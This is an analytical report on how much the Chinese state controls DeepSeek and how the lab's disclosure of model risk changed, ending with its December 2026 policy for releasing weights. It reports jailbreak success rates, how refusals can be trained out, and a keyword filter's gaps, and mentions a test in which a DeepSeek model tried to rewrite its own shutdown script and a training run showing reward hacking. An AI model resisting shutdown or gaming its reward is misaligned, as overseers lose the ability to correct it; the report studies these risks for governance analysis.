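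The state investors have even fewer votes. In the first round, only the national fund reportedly kept its voting rights, and its original stake is now about 0.2 per cent of the company. The terms of the second round may differ. But even if every state investor in that round could vote, and the party, which appoints the heads of the largest state companies, made them all vote together, they would have about 5 per cent of the votes. Under Chinese company law, a shareholder needs more than a third of the votes to block a change to a company's articles, and all the second-round investors together hold about half of that.

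The state could not use its shares to make DeepSeek run a safety test or delay a model. Investors can still apply pressure in other ways. China Mobile, for example, sells cloud computing and could decline to offer a model it had concerns about. Commercial pressure may matter more than political pressure. Yicai Global observed that DeepSeek is now under market pressure to produce business results that match its funding. Most of that money came from private investors, who also want those results.

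### Export rules

Export law bears more directly on the decision to release a model. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November. In the meantime, exporters of any listed technology had to register with the Commerce Ministry first, even if the export was already under way.

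For DeepSeek, the most important distinction in the export controls is between using a model on its developer's servers and obtaining the model itself. A commerce ministry spokesman told Xinhua (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*) that the controls don't cover apps, websites or API access (which lets other software send questions to a model), even when the underlying model is restricted. They also don't cover lightweight versions that run on a user's own device, but they do cover installing a restricted model on servers abroad.

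An open-weight release makes the technology available to anyone, so the rule, read strictly, would have ended DeepSeek's practice of releasing its models this way. The ministries avoided that with two exceptions. The controls do not cover technology already made public through open releases or academic papers. New open-source releases will get automatic licences, which the spokesman said would let exporters proceed almost as soon as they file.

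Some export-control thresholds for large models appeared on Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports them as more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the top ten in the world. The third would cover any Chinese model that reached the frontier, however small. Companies could not export a large model trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the most sensitive class. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) lists AI agents that serve national defence and core government affairs under the same ban.

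The same account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration and could release models openly and license them abroad. Stan noted that DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters. MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong, told the exchange the next day that it had registered. A notice from 第一财经 (Yicai), *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026), reports that the filing covers some models MiniMax had recently released and some it expected to release. At least one company has therefore completed the procedure. For DeepSeek, the only evidence is the account's announcement. The account has close ties to the state and is credible on such a point, but it did not say which models DeepSeek registered.

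The announcement describes something closer to a notification than to an examination and approval of the models, although several headlines described the two companies as "cleared". An exporter gives its own details and the recipient's, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. The recipient and destination are presumably hard to fill in for a model that anyone can download. Only the intended use bears on what a model could help someone do, and none of the items would show officials whether DeepSeek had tested a model's knowledge of pathogens.

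The industry mostly welcomed the arrangement. In *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), from the financial news agency Cailian (财联社), the founder of a start-up that sells AI to foreign businesses said companies had held back abroad because they had to guess where the legal limits lay. A brokerage analyst expected registration to reassure foreign customers. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) took a similar view but stressed that Beijing wants to keep control over how the technology leaves the country.

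Safety is one of the official reasons for the proposal. The draft, a legal measure backed by penalties, would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. In the ministry's question-and-answer text, 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the spokesman warned of harm to "the common security of humanity" if hostile groups obtained such technology, and said that AI must stay under human control.

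How far this reaches depends on how officials treat a general-purpose model that can also write malware. They might reserve the ban for specialised tools, in which case it would rarely affect DeepSeek. Or they might decide that a model which finds vulnerabilities well enough counts as a tool for finding them. DeepSeek would then need an ordinary licence for a release for which it had expected only to file paperwork. The ministry can also tighten the automatic licence by issuing a notice that requires registration in further cases.

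Under these rules, officials could stop an open-weight release for reasons of safety, secrecy or trade, but only before the weights are online, because the exception for public technology applies from then on. The rules would not help officials get a model released if Liang wanted to withhold it.

### Regulators

The Cyberspace Administration has the most direct legal power over DeepSeek's chatbot. Since August 2023, companies have needed approval before offering a language model to the Chinese public, according to The Decoder's *China's AI boom continues as 40 new models clear regulatory hurdles*. Ye's *China approves over 40 AI models for public use* counts more than 40 approvals in the first six months, in four batches. Companies register their models through a process usually called filing, which comes with the content tests that the regulator's audit teams care about. Because the rule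 covers public services in China, the regulator could in principle keep a model out of DeepSeek's Chinese app while people abroad remained free to download the weights, though few Chinese companies would publish a model that the regulator had just rejected.

DeepSeek's standing has not exempted it from enforcement. On 30 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced a campaign against AI applications, aimed at data security and harmful content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application over data security*. The regulator published the first results on 6 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* lists DeepSeek among the companies involved, along with Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax. This is the firmest evidence of enforcement involving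 DeepSeek, because the regulator announced it itself.

A more serious inquiry reportedly followed in September. It began after Anthropic published a report on 10 September accusing seven Chinese labs of sending requests to its Claude models and training their own models on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek, all within 14 days in July. It also said DeepSeek and another lab, Moonshot, had passed real users' conversations to Anthropic's models, including names, email addresses and company information. A Chinese regulator would see this as Chinese companies handing their users' data to an American company.

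The Information reported the inquiry in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, citing people with knowledge of it. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) says that the Cyberspace Administration summoned all seven labs, questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot, and had not decided on any penalty by 22 September. Neither company commented. Many outlets soon carried the story, but their accounts trace back to The Information, and Stan stated that her outlet had not verified it. The inquiry is plausible, since policing data that leaves China is part of the regulator's job, but unlike the July campaign, it has not been officially confirmed.

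If the story is accurate, being a national champion did not spare DeepSeek. Alibaba was not the focus, although Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to it. Jing Yang, one of the reporters who broke the story, said this was because the examples in Anthropic's report pointed to DeepSeek and Moonshot.

The regulator can order a product off the market without going to court, so a company under investigation has a strong incentive to satisfy it. But both inquiries concerned content or data, so an engineer at DeepSeek could have cited them to support stricter handling of user data, but not more money for tests of dangerous abilities.

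### Chips

DeepSeek's main constraint is computing power, and to buy Nvidia's better chips it needs consent from both Washington, which controls what Nvidia may sell to China, and Beijing, which controls what Chinese companies may buy. The Standard's *China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips* reports, citing unnamed sources, that China's industry and commerce ministries had approved purchases of the H200 by DeepSeek and three other companies, with conditions that the state planning commission was still working out. None of the three bodies answered requests for comment, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had not heard of any such approval.

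Control over chip purchases may be the state's strongest means of influencing DeepSeek, and it has the fewest published limits. If officials can attach conditions to a purchase, they could require anything, including a safety test or a delayed release. Nobody has reported a condition of that sort. A requirement to buy Chinese chips as well seems much more likely, and it would fit Angela Huyue Zhang's view that the state's investment is meant to tie DeepSeek to domestic hardware. The second funding round also suggests this aim, since its investors included the state-owned chip manufacturer SMIC and the memory maker CXMT.

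### Does Liang still decide?

By the ordinary standards of company control, Liang controls DeepSeek. In June he put in more of his own money than any outside investor did. He took the non-voting investors' money into an entity of his own, and the state fund that people expected to lead the round did not lead it. If every investor in the second round turned against him, he could outvote them several times over. The officials who drafted the export rules also seem to have accommodated companies like his. The ministry said it had consulted the main companies beforehand, and the draft exempts or fast-tracks nearly everything an open-weight lab does. The state wants DeepSeek to succeed, and it would be hard to punish the company severely without damaging the achievement that officials have been praising since 2025.

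The opposing argument is that the state has seldom needed shares to influence a company. Meta had to give Manus back, although nobody has suggested that the government outvoted anyone there. DeepSeek needs officials' goodwill to buy chips, run its app in China, publish its models abroad and, reportedly, send its leading staff on a trip. A founder in that position would act on a remark at a meeting, or on a guess about what officials would prefer, and neither would leave a written record. Xi's invitation in February 2025 may have given the state more influence of this kind than the 30 billion yuan that followed.

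Both accounts can be right, because they concern different decisions. Most of the state's powers over DeepSeek apply to things that cross China's border, such as investment, chips, user data, model weights and people. At home, regulators concentrate on what the chatbot says. Officials could almost certainly stop DeepSeek from publishing a model, with or without the new export rules, but blocking a release doesn't ensure that anyone competently tests whether the model would help someone make a pathogen. Somebody at DeepSeek has to want that test, pay for it and take the result seriously, and no reported state power has taken those decisions away from Liang.

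Outsiders have a harder time judging who decides what DeepSeek tells the public, because they would not learn of a request to keep a test result quiet. A stock market listing would make DeepSeek's relationship with the state a little easier to see, because the company would have to tell investors about its dealings with regulators. MiniMax itself announced its export registration to the Hong Kong exchange, whereas the public learned of DeepSeek's from an account linked to state television. A listing would also end the five-year lock-up early.

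## Whether DeepSeek discloses more or less about risk than before

DeepSeek now tells the public more about the risks of its models than it did before Liang met Xi, and it has not become more secretive about how it builds them. In September 2025 it published detailed results on how often R1 gives harmful answers, and in December 2026 it published rules for dealing with systemic risk. It has disclosed the least about dangerous capabilities, such as whether a particular model could help someone attack a power grid or grow a pathogen.

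### What DeepSeek disclosed before the state took notice

DeepSeek was already publishing safety test results in January 2024, in a section of *DeepSeek LLM*, the paper on its first large chat model. A team of 20 people wrote 2,400 test questions about discrimination, crime, trade secrets and similar matters, and DeepSeek reported how many of the model's answers were safe.

By the end of that year the section was gone. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) has a "Safety" column in a table of results, but it measures how well V3 judges other models' answers. DeepSeek acknowledged that the model needs a lot of hardware and could run faster, and expected better hardware to solve both problems. It also listed research plans for architecture, training data, reasoning and evaluation. The evaluation plan addressed researchers' tendency to tune models to a fixed set of benchmarks, which can give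 a misleading impression of what a model can do. The *DeepSeek-V3* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, listed safety policies as "Unknown".

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from January, included slightly more about safety. DeepSeek explained that the last stage of training aimed partly at harmlessness, and that it checked the model's written reasoning for harmful content as well as the final answer, but it gave no figures for how well this worked. It reported that R1 scored 63.7 on a test of factual questions in Chinese, below V3's 68.0, mainly because R1 refused "certain queries" after safety training. Without that training, DeepSeek said, R1 would have scored above 70. DeepSeek did not identify the queries, and the matching passage in the later version of the paper omits the explanation, although the scores are still in the table. The later version therefore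 has slightly less disclosure about the sort of refusal that Chinese regulators care about.

In the same paper, DeepSeek was unusually open about its methods. It printed its training template, described how it rewarded the model, and reported two approaches that had failed. The model card released with the weights was also written for engineers, and gave benchmark scores, recommended settings and licence terms.

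In December 2024 DeepSeek was one of 17 Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works under government guidance. The companies promised to set up teams responsible for risk, to red-team their models (test them by attacking them) and to be more open about their safety measures. A month later DeepSeek released R1 without publishing any red-teaming results. The pledge was voluntary, so nobody could hold DeepSeek to it. It matters mainly for its date, because DeepSeek signed it before Liang had met either leader.

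DeepSeek did not join a more demanding pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including the Chinese lab Zhipu, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised that, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025, they would publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how they would stay below them. DeepSeek was little known abroad at the time of the Seoul summit, so its absence there is weak evidence of its attitude. It was widely known by the Paris summit and still had not signed.

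### What peer review added

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a revised account of R1, appeared in Nature on 17 September. R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the referees' comments led the team to describe the model in less human terms and to add details about its training data and safety. One referee was Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, the site from which most people download open models. He said that unless labs publish much of their process, it "becomes very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks or not".

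The revised *DeepSeek-R1* has an ethics statement and a long safety report in its supplement. In the statement, DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbreak (an input designed to make a model ignore its safety training) could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. It also acknowledged that people can undo the model's protections by training it further. These were outsiders' main worries about open-weight reasoning models.

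The safety report starts with the filter on DeepSeek's own service. Software compares each user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question, R1's answer and eleven rules to V3, which decides whether the answer breaks a rule. The service can then withdraw the answer. DeepSeek printed the rules in full. One requires answers to comply with local policies and laws. Another forbids advice on hacking and on making weapons or "controlled biochemicals". A dangerous question that contains none of the keywords would presumably never reach V3, but DeepSeek only outlined the list.

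DeepSeek then tested R1 with and without the filter, a comparison that matters because R1 is an open-weight model. The researchers wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal, and found that its grades matched human grades more than 95 per cent of the time in a sample. In a second test, they attached the questions to jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232.

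| Share of answers graded unsafe | Plain questions | Questions with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 without the filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| V3 with the filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba, open weights) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

DeepSeek would not have published the first row if it had wanted to hide bad news. Someone who downloads R1 and adds a stock jailbreak gets an unsafe answer about six times in seven. The filter reduces this to about one in 23, mostly because the filtered service refused 87.3 per cent of the jailbreak questions.

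DeepSeek described R1's safety more favourably than its own results justify. It wrote that R1 does "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. This is roughly true with the filter on, when 6.6 per cent of those answers were unsafe. With the filter off, the figure was 28.9 per cent, the worst of any model in the comparison. DeepSeek also attributed the jailbreak problems to the missing filter, and grouped Qwen with its own models as open systems that are more vulnerable than closed ones. But jailbreaks raised Qwen's rate of unsafe answers by 15.9 points, about the same as Claude's 15.5. V3 without its filter also did far better than R1, which shares its base model. The extra training that turned this base into a reasoning model is therefore a more likely cause than open release, and DeepSeek did not discuss that possibility in its comments on the jailbreak results.

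On six public benchmarks, R1 averaged 95.0 out of 100 for safety with the filter and 85.9 without it. The whole difference came from one benchmark, HarmBench, where R1's score fell from 89.3 to 35.0 without the filter. DeepSeek explained that R1 did badly on copyright, for instance by giving out song lyrics when asked. DeepSeek also translated its own questions into 50 languages and found that R1 without the filter scored 74.2 per cent, close to GPT-4o's 75.2, and was not markedly weak in any language.

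The timing of the safety report is less impressive. DeepSeek copied several of the benchmark scores in April 2025 from HELM, a Stanford University evaluation platform, and compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a month after R1. At least some of the tests in the report therefore took place after R1's release. By the time the report appeared, people had downloaded R1 without the filter 10.9 million times from Hugging Face. Nobody who installed it in the first months could have learned from DeepSeek how much protection the filter provided.

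The tests also measure only how often R1 answers a harmful question, not whether the answer would work. If a user asks how to break into a hospital's network and R1 responds with instructions, a refusal test records an unsafe answer whether those instructions are useless or expert. A test of dangerous capabilities would have the model attempt the break-in on a practice network, or have specialists check whether its instructions helped a beginner. The safety report contains no such test, although capabilities matter more than refusals in an open-weight model because users can train the refusals out.

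DeepSeek used 40 questions for each topic, from terrorism to the ethics of marriage. That is enough for a general check on content but covers the worst cases thinly. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover*, a post about a critique of the Nature paper published in another journal, lists "limited safety evaluations" among the paper's faults, along with secrecy about the training data. The criticism is fair, though few developers of rival models had submitted their safety claims to peer review.

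### Published assurances and unpublished tests

On 1 September 2025, two weeks before the Nature paper, DeepSeek posted an explanation for ordinary users of how it trains its models. New Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect that day, and the South China Morning Post noted that Beijing was increasing its oversight of the industry. DeepSeek described how a model predicts text and how it removes hate speech, pornography and violence from the training data. It also disclosed that a small part of the material for later training may come from users' conversations, which it anonymises, and that users can opt out.

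The part on risk covered two kinds: the immaturity of the technology and its misuse. On immaturity, DeepSeek warned that models make things up. On misuse, it listed privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination, and added that "the technology itself is neutral". It did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. DeepSeek said it had internal systems for managing risk, assessed the safety of its models and carried out red teaming. However, it did not name anyone responsible for this work or give any results, so readers had to take these claims on trust.

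The press soon reported that DeepSeek did more testing than its documents showed. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relayed a South China Morning Post story in which unnamed sources said DeepSeek had completed an evaluation of its models for frontier risks. The evaluation's scope and date were unknown, and DeepSeek did not comment. The story resembles the anonymous claim on LessWrong that DeepSeek runs tests it does not mention. Both may come from the same people, so neither should count as independent confirmation of the other. The story is still plausible, because DeepSeek had publicly claimed to assess its models' safety, and a lab that could run thousands of jailbreak tests for Nature could also have run some tests of hacking skill.

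If the report is true, it affects how one judges the lab, because tests can change what a developer does even when nobody outside sees them. A worrying result might lead DeepSeek to retrain a model or hold back a release, and it gives a concerned researcher evidence to bring to Liang. People who think DeepSeek did little about systemic risk because it was small and busy would have to explain why it ran the tests.

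Unpublished tests are much less useful to everyone else. A hospital or start-up that installs a DeepSeek model has to decide what protections to add without seeing the results. Outside scientists cannot check whether the tests were hard enough to find anything. Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold details, since a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone cause harm. But a developer can publish a score, or the level of risk it assigned, without those details. DeepSeek published neither at the time.

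Chang and Hsiao linked the silence to Beijing's caution, which they said leads companies to keep information about AI risk confidential. That would fit the view that state backing makes a lab more secretive, though a careful lab that reported only to officials would look the same from outside. But DeepSeek published its embarrassing jailbreak results in the same month, so it was willing to disclose some things that looked bad. It stayed silent on the subject where publishing results would reveal the most about what a Chinese model could do to an adversary.

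### Stronger models, familiar limitations

DeepSeek described its next models' shortcomings the same way as before, even though it now had a safety report to build on. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) announced a model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5 on reasoning tests, and a more powerful variant that had reached gold-medal standard in international olympiads in mathematics and programming. It acknowledged three limitations: the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models, used more text to reach an equally good answer, and was worse at complex tasks. These limitations cover only where the model trailed its competitors, not how someone could misuse it.

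The results in *DeepSeek-V4* (June 2026) make it harder to excuse any report that leaves out risk. V4 matched GPT-5.4 in programming competitions, which according to DeepSeek was the first time an open model had equalled a closed one, and it would have ranked 23rd among the human contestants on Codeforces. It also did well on tests of using many different software tools. DeepSeek conceded that V4 still trailed closed models at longer programming jobs. These results are useful to a computer security specialist, since programming and using tools are a large part of hacking. But competitive programming is a poor substitute for a test on a practice network, and most users would not know how to predict the result of one from the other.

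DeepSeek has since added a transparency centre to its website. Liu reported that DeepSeek posted its December 2026 policy on systemic risk there. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it sets conditions for releasing weights. DeepSeek posted only a summary, so outsiders still cannot read the full rules. The summary nonetheless addresses much of what the Seoul signatories had promised to publish by February 2025. DeepSeek was not a signatory, and its policy came 22 months after that deadline.

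### Marks from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts marks each company in six areas:

- how it assesses risks;
- the harm its current models do;
- its safety framework, meaning its written rules for dangerous capabilities;
- its plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's;
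- its governance and accountability;
- the information it shares.

The panel grades on the American school scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is a fail. DeepSeek was not in the first edition, in December 2024. In July 2025 it received an F with 0.37 points, the lowest score of the seven companies. In December 2025 it rose to a D with 1.02 points and scored higher than Alibaba.

The rise fits with what DeepSeek published in between, above all the Nature supplement, but it deserves little weight. Zhipu also went from an F to a D over the same months, from 0.62 to 1.12, so something common to Chinese labs, or to how the panel judged them, may account for part of the change. The institute cautioned in July that it was grading companies on self-regulation, which is less established in China, where firms rely more on the state's rules. A lab that reports to a ministry and not to the public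 will do badly on such an index however careful it is, so the marks are a reasonable measure of disclosure but a poor measure of safety.

### Two kinds of openness

DeepSeek was very open about its methods at the start and became slightly more so. The Nature supplement added the settings for each stage of R1's training and the cost of turning V3's base model into R1, about $294,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed. It also covers reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better, and shows a training run in which R1's helpfulness scores rose while its programming got worse. DeepSeek has kept publishing technical reports with its main models and kept releasing weights through 2026, so any official pressure to guard its engineering secrets had little visible effect.

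The exception is training data, which DeepSeek was secretive about before and still is. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of a December 2025 index by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gave the company zero for identifying its main public datasets and zero for naming the software that collects text from the web. During the Nature review, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though its base model would have taken in whatever AI-written text was already on the web, but it kept the data itself private. Competition and copyright are sufficient reasons for a lab to do this, and many American labs do the same.

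DeepSeek disclosed less about harmful content in the V3 report than in the 2024 paper on its first model, and this drop came before the state embraced the company. Disclosure about harmful content then rose sharply in September 2025, while disclosure about systemic risk hardly changed until December 2026. In the table below, a dash means that the document is not known to disclose the item.

| Document | Dangerous-capability results | Outside testers | Risk thresholds | Responsible body | Incidents |
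|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, December 2024 | — | — | — | — | — |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, first version, January 2025 | — | — | — | — | — |
| Explanation of training methods, September 2025 | — | — | — | Internal systems, with nobody named | — |
| R1 paper in Nature, September 2025 | — (refusals and jailbreaks only) | Some HELM scores, from after the release | — | — | — |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, December 2025 | — | — | — | — | — |
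| *DeepSeek-V4*, June 2026 | — | — | — | — | — |
| Summary of the risk policy, December 2026 | — | Experts may join the committee when needed | Three levels and a red line, a level of risk that DeepSeek's models must not reach | An ethics committee | — |

The last row fills the two columns on rules and leaves the first one empty. The public can learn from a threshold what DeepSeek intends to do if a test goes badly, but to know whether it does so, outsiders would also need the test results for a particular model. According to Liu, the policy has DeepSeek keep an internal record of its reasoning on the most capable models. Outside testing has changed least, apart from a commissioned report by Concordia AI. The HELM scores in the Nature paper came from an independent platform, but Stanford could test the model without DeepSeek's help because anyone could download it.

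DeepSeek also hasn't made a practice of reporting incidents. In late January 2025 it told users that large-scale attacks on its service had forced it to limit new registrations, but it could hardly have hidden this. That same week the security company Wiz found one of DeepSeek's databases, containing users' chats and secret keys, open to anyone on the internet. DeepSeek closed it quickly after Wiz got in touch, but left Wiz to tell the public. In September 2026 Anthropic, not DeepSeek, reported that users' conversations might have gone to Anthropic.

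## DeepSeek's December 2026 policy on when to release model weights

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of the rules it will use to decide whether a new model is safe enough for its weights to be released. It had released the weights of its main models since 2023 without publishing any level of danger at which it would withhold them. Under the new rules, DeepSeek will still normally release weights, but a model that rivals the best in the world at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks, must first pass extra checks. If the model fails them, DeepSeek may still offer it through its website and API without releasing the weights.

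DeepSeek wrote the policy as an internal framework and can revise it. IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reported that it covers systemic risks from "high-impact dual-use capabilities", meaning powerful abilities that can be used for good or harm. DeepSeek opened the document by acknowledging growing research suggesting that frontier models may already be able to cause systemic harm. Fifteen months earlier, its explanation for ordinary users had listed ways people might misuse AI but had not included weapons or cyberattacks.

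### Four risks and two ways to release a model

DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Liu reported that DeepSeek worries that AI makes it much easier for malicious people to get started on attacks, for instance by helping them design a weapon. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion or deception to change what large numbers of people believe or do.

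DeepSeek defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model. Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, a report for the Beijing News, wrote that this includes a model copying itself, improving itself, deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power and building other AI systems on its own. Many of DeepSeek's critics would have listed much the same behaviour. The policy's four areas do not include ordinary content safety, so a model's answers about Tiananmen Square should not affect whether DeepSeek releases its weights under this policy.

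DeepSeek also distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. A model that can deceive people but shows no tendency to do so is a different case from one that deceives them regularly. The harm either could cause also depends on the tools and money it can use and on where it is deployed.

That last point explains why DeepSeek now approves models separately for its hosted service, which people reach through the website or the API, and for release as open weights, mostly under the permissive MIT licence. Guardrails protect only the hosted service, so approval for it does not extend to releasing the weights, and DeepSeek could host a model without ever releasing its weights.

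### What DeepSeek tests

Each evaluation has to answer three questions in order:

1. What is the model capable of?
2. Does it tend to use that capability?
3. Can the protections available in the channel reduce the resulting risk to an acceptable level?

In biology, for example, testers would first check whether the model knows enough to guide someone through growing a dangerous pathogen. They would then check whether it gives that guidance when asked, and finally whether the protections around it would stop enough of the people who ask.

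The question about capability is the most important addition, because DeepSeek's safety report in Nature covered only the other two. DeepSeek must now find out whether a model's answers would work, even if the model has a high refusal rate.

If DeepSeek plans to release a model's weights, it must also run the tests with the filters on its service switched off. This matters because R1's jailbreak results were far worse without the filter.

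However, switching off the filters imitates only a user who runs the model unmodified. A more determined user would train the refusals away. Zhao and ChinaTechNews both describe the test as one that removes the service's protections, and neither mentions a test in which DeepSeek tries to train away the refusals. Without one, the answer about the model's tendencies is of limited use for open weights. The answer about capability is more reliable, because further training can bring out knowledge that a model already has, but teaching it virology from nothing takes much more work.

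The policy groups DeepSeek's protections into three layers, according to Zhidx's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), the most detailed press account. The first is training, in which DeepSeek vets its data sources, filters the text and then trains the model on high-quality labelled examples. The second is the guardrails on its service. The third applies to open weights and consists mainly of documents: a model card, in some cases a technical report, and licence terms that cover the harms in the four areas. Although such terms may restrain a company, they will hardly restrain someone planning an attack, so most of the protection in a downloaded model has to come from its training.

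### Three tiers

DeepSeek does not set a fixed score above which a model is too dangerous. It compares each candidate with two groups of existing models. One contains the strongest models that anyone can download, and the other the leading models that their developers offer only through a controlled service. These comparisons put the candidate in one of three tiers, L1 to L3, and the decision about its weights runs roughly as follows:

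1. DeepSeek tests the candidate in each of the four areas and compares it there with both groups.
2. If the candidate is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, it is L1. DeepSeek may put it online and release the weights once it has passed the usual safety assessment.
3. If it equals or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the leading closed ones, it is L2. DeepSeek must then carry out a red-line analysis, apply its protections strictly, consider releasing the model in stages and get the explicit approval of its ethics committee.
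4. If it equals or beats the leading closed models, it is L3. DeepSeek must keep the weights private unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin and the company has recorded that margin internally. The committee has to approve this release too.
5. If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it does not go ahead with the release.

Phoenix Tech's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) reported that in that last case DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. Removing a capability is the hardest of these to do well, because tests may not distinguish a model that has lost the capability from one that has only learned not to show it.

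A model gets a separate tier in each area, regardless of its overall ranking. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also stressed this point. Separate tiers close a loophole, because a model with middling average scores could still be the best in the world at finding software vulnerabilities. DeepSeek cannot release a model's weights for one area and withhold them for another, so the worst of the four results presumably decides what happens to the weights. For DeepSeek, the worst result is likely to be in cyberattacks, since V4 had already matched a leading closed model in programming competitions by June 2026 and nothing comparable is known about its abilities in biology.

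Accounts differ on what DeepSeek compares. Zhidx describes an L1 model as one with lower risk than the strongest open-weight model, while Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes it as one with lower capabilities. The difference could matter because comparing capabilities alone would not show, for example, that R1 is easier to jailbreak than V3.

The red-line analysis is the part of the procedure that does not depend on other companies' models. DeepSeek took its red-line categories from a framework published by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The safety margin is the distance between a red line and the risk that remains after all protections. For example, a red line in biology might be that an untrained person could make a known pathogen with the model's help. The margin would be wide if volunteers using the model still failed at several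 stages of harmless practice work, and narrow if they failed only at the final stage. Another round of model training might remove a narrow margin.

DeepSeek then combines its test results with a model of how the harm would come about. For each kind of harm, it records how severe it would be, how likely it is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, how much risk this release adds (its marginal contribution), and its cumulative contribution. Recording uncertainty is good practice because specialists disagree widely about how much a chatbot helps someone who also has a search engine and a textbook, and a bare estimate would hide that disagreement.

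### How a rival's release can change the tier

V4 Pro 0813, a version of V4 that Concordia AI tested at DeepSeek's request, would be L1 if it was weaker than the strongest open-weight model in every area. DeepSeek could release such a model without a red-line analysis or a committee vote. This classification is an inference from the rules, not DeepSeek's own. The tier would also be a poor guide to how the model behaves. Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model without guardrails tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time, and many committees would want to discuss that result whatever other companies had released.

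The comparison also means that a model's tier can fall while the model stays the same. This follows from the rules, though DeepSeek has not spelled it out. The scores below are invented and represent results on a test of hacking skill.

| | DeepSeek's candidate | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, in March | 45 | 40 | 70 | L2 |
| Model A, after a rival releases stronger weights in April | 45 | 50 | 70 | L1 |
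| Model B, in March | 75 | 40 | 70 | L3 |
| Model B, after a closed lab improves its service in April | 75 | 40 | 80 | L2 |

DeepSeek would need the committee's approval to release Model A in March but not in April, although the model could break into just as many networks in both months. A team that expected difficulty getting approval could wait for a competitor to release its model first. Because nobody can recall public weights, the standard set by open models can only rise.

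DeepSeek reasonably replies that a release should be judged by the risk it adds. If criminals can already download a model that scores 50, a second one that scores 45 gives them little new. Withholding it would barely hinder them, but honest users would lose something useful. DeepSeek weighs the added risk against the benefits of open weights, which it says speed up research, let outsiders inspect a model, let users keep data on their own premises and allow defenders to adapt a model to their own systems.

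The reply works for Model A if the two models are interchangeable, but they may not be. DeepSeek's models have often been cheap to run, and a slightly weaker model that fits on one machine could reach many people who could not use a stronger one that needs a whole rack. A comparison of test scores would not show this difference, though a careful estimate of marginal contribution should.

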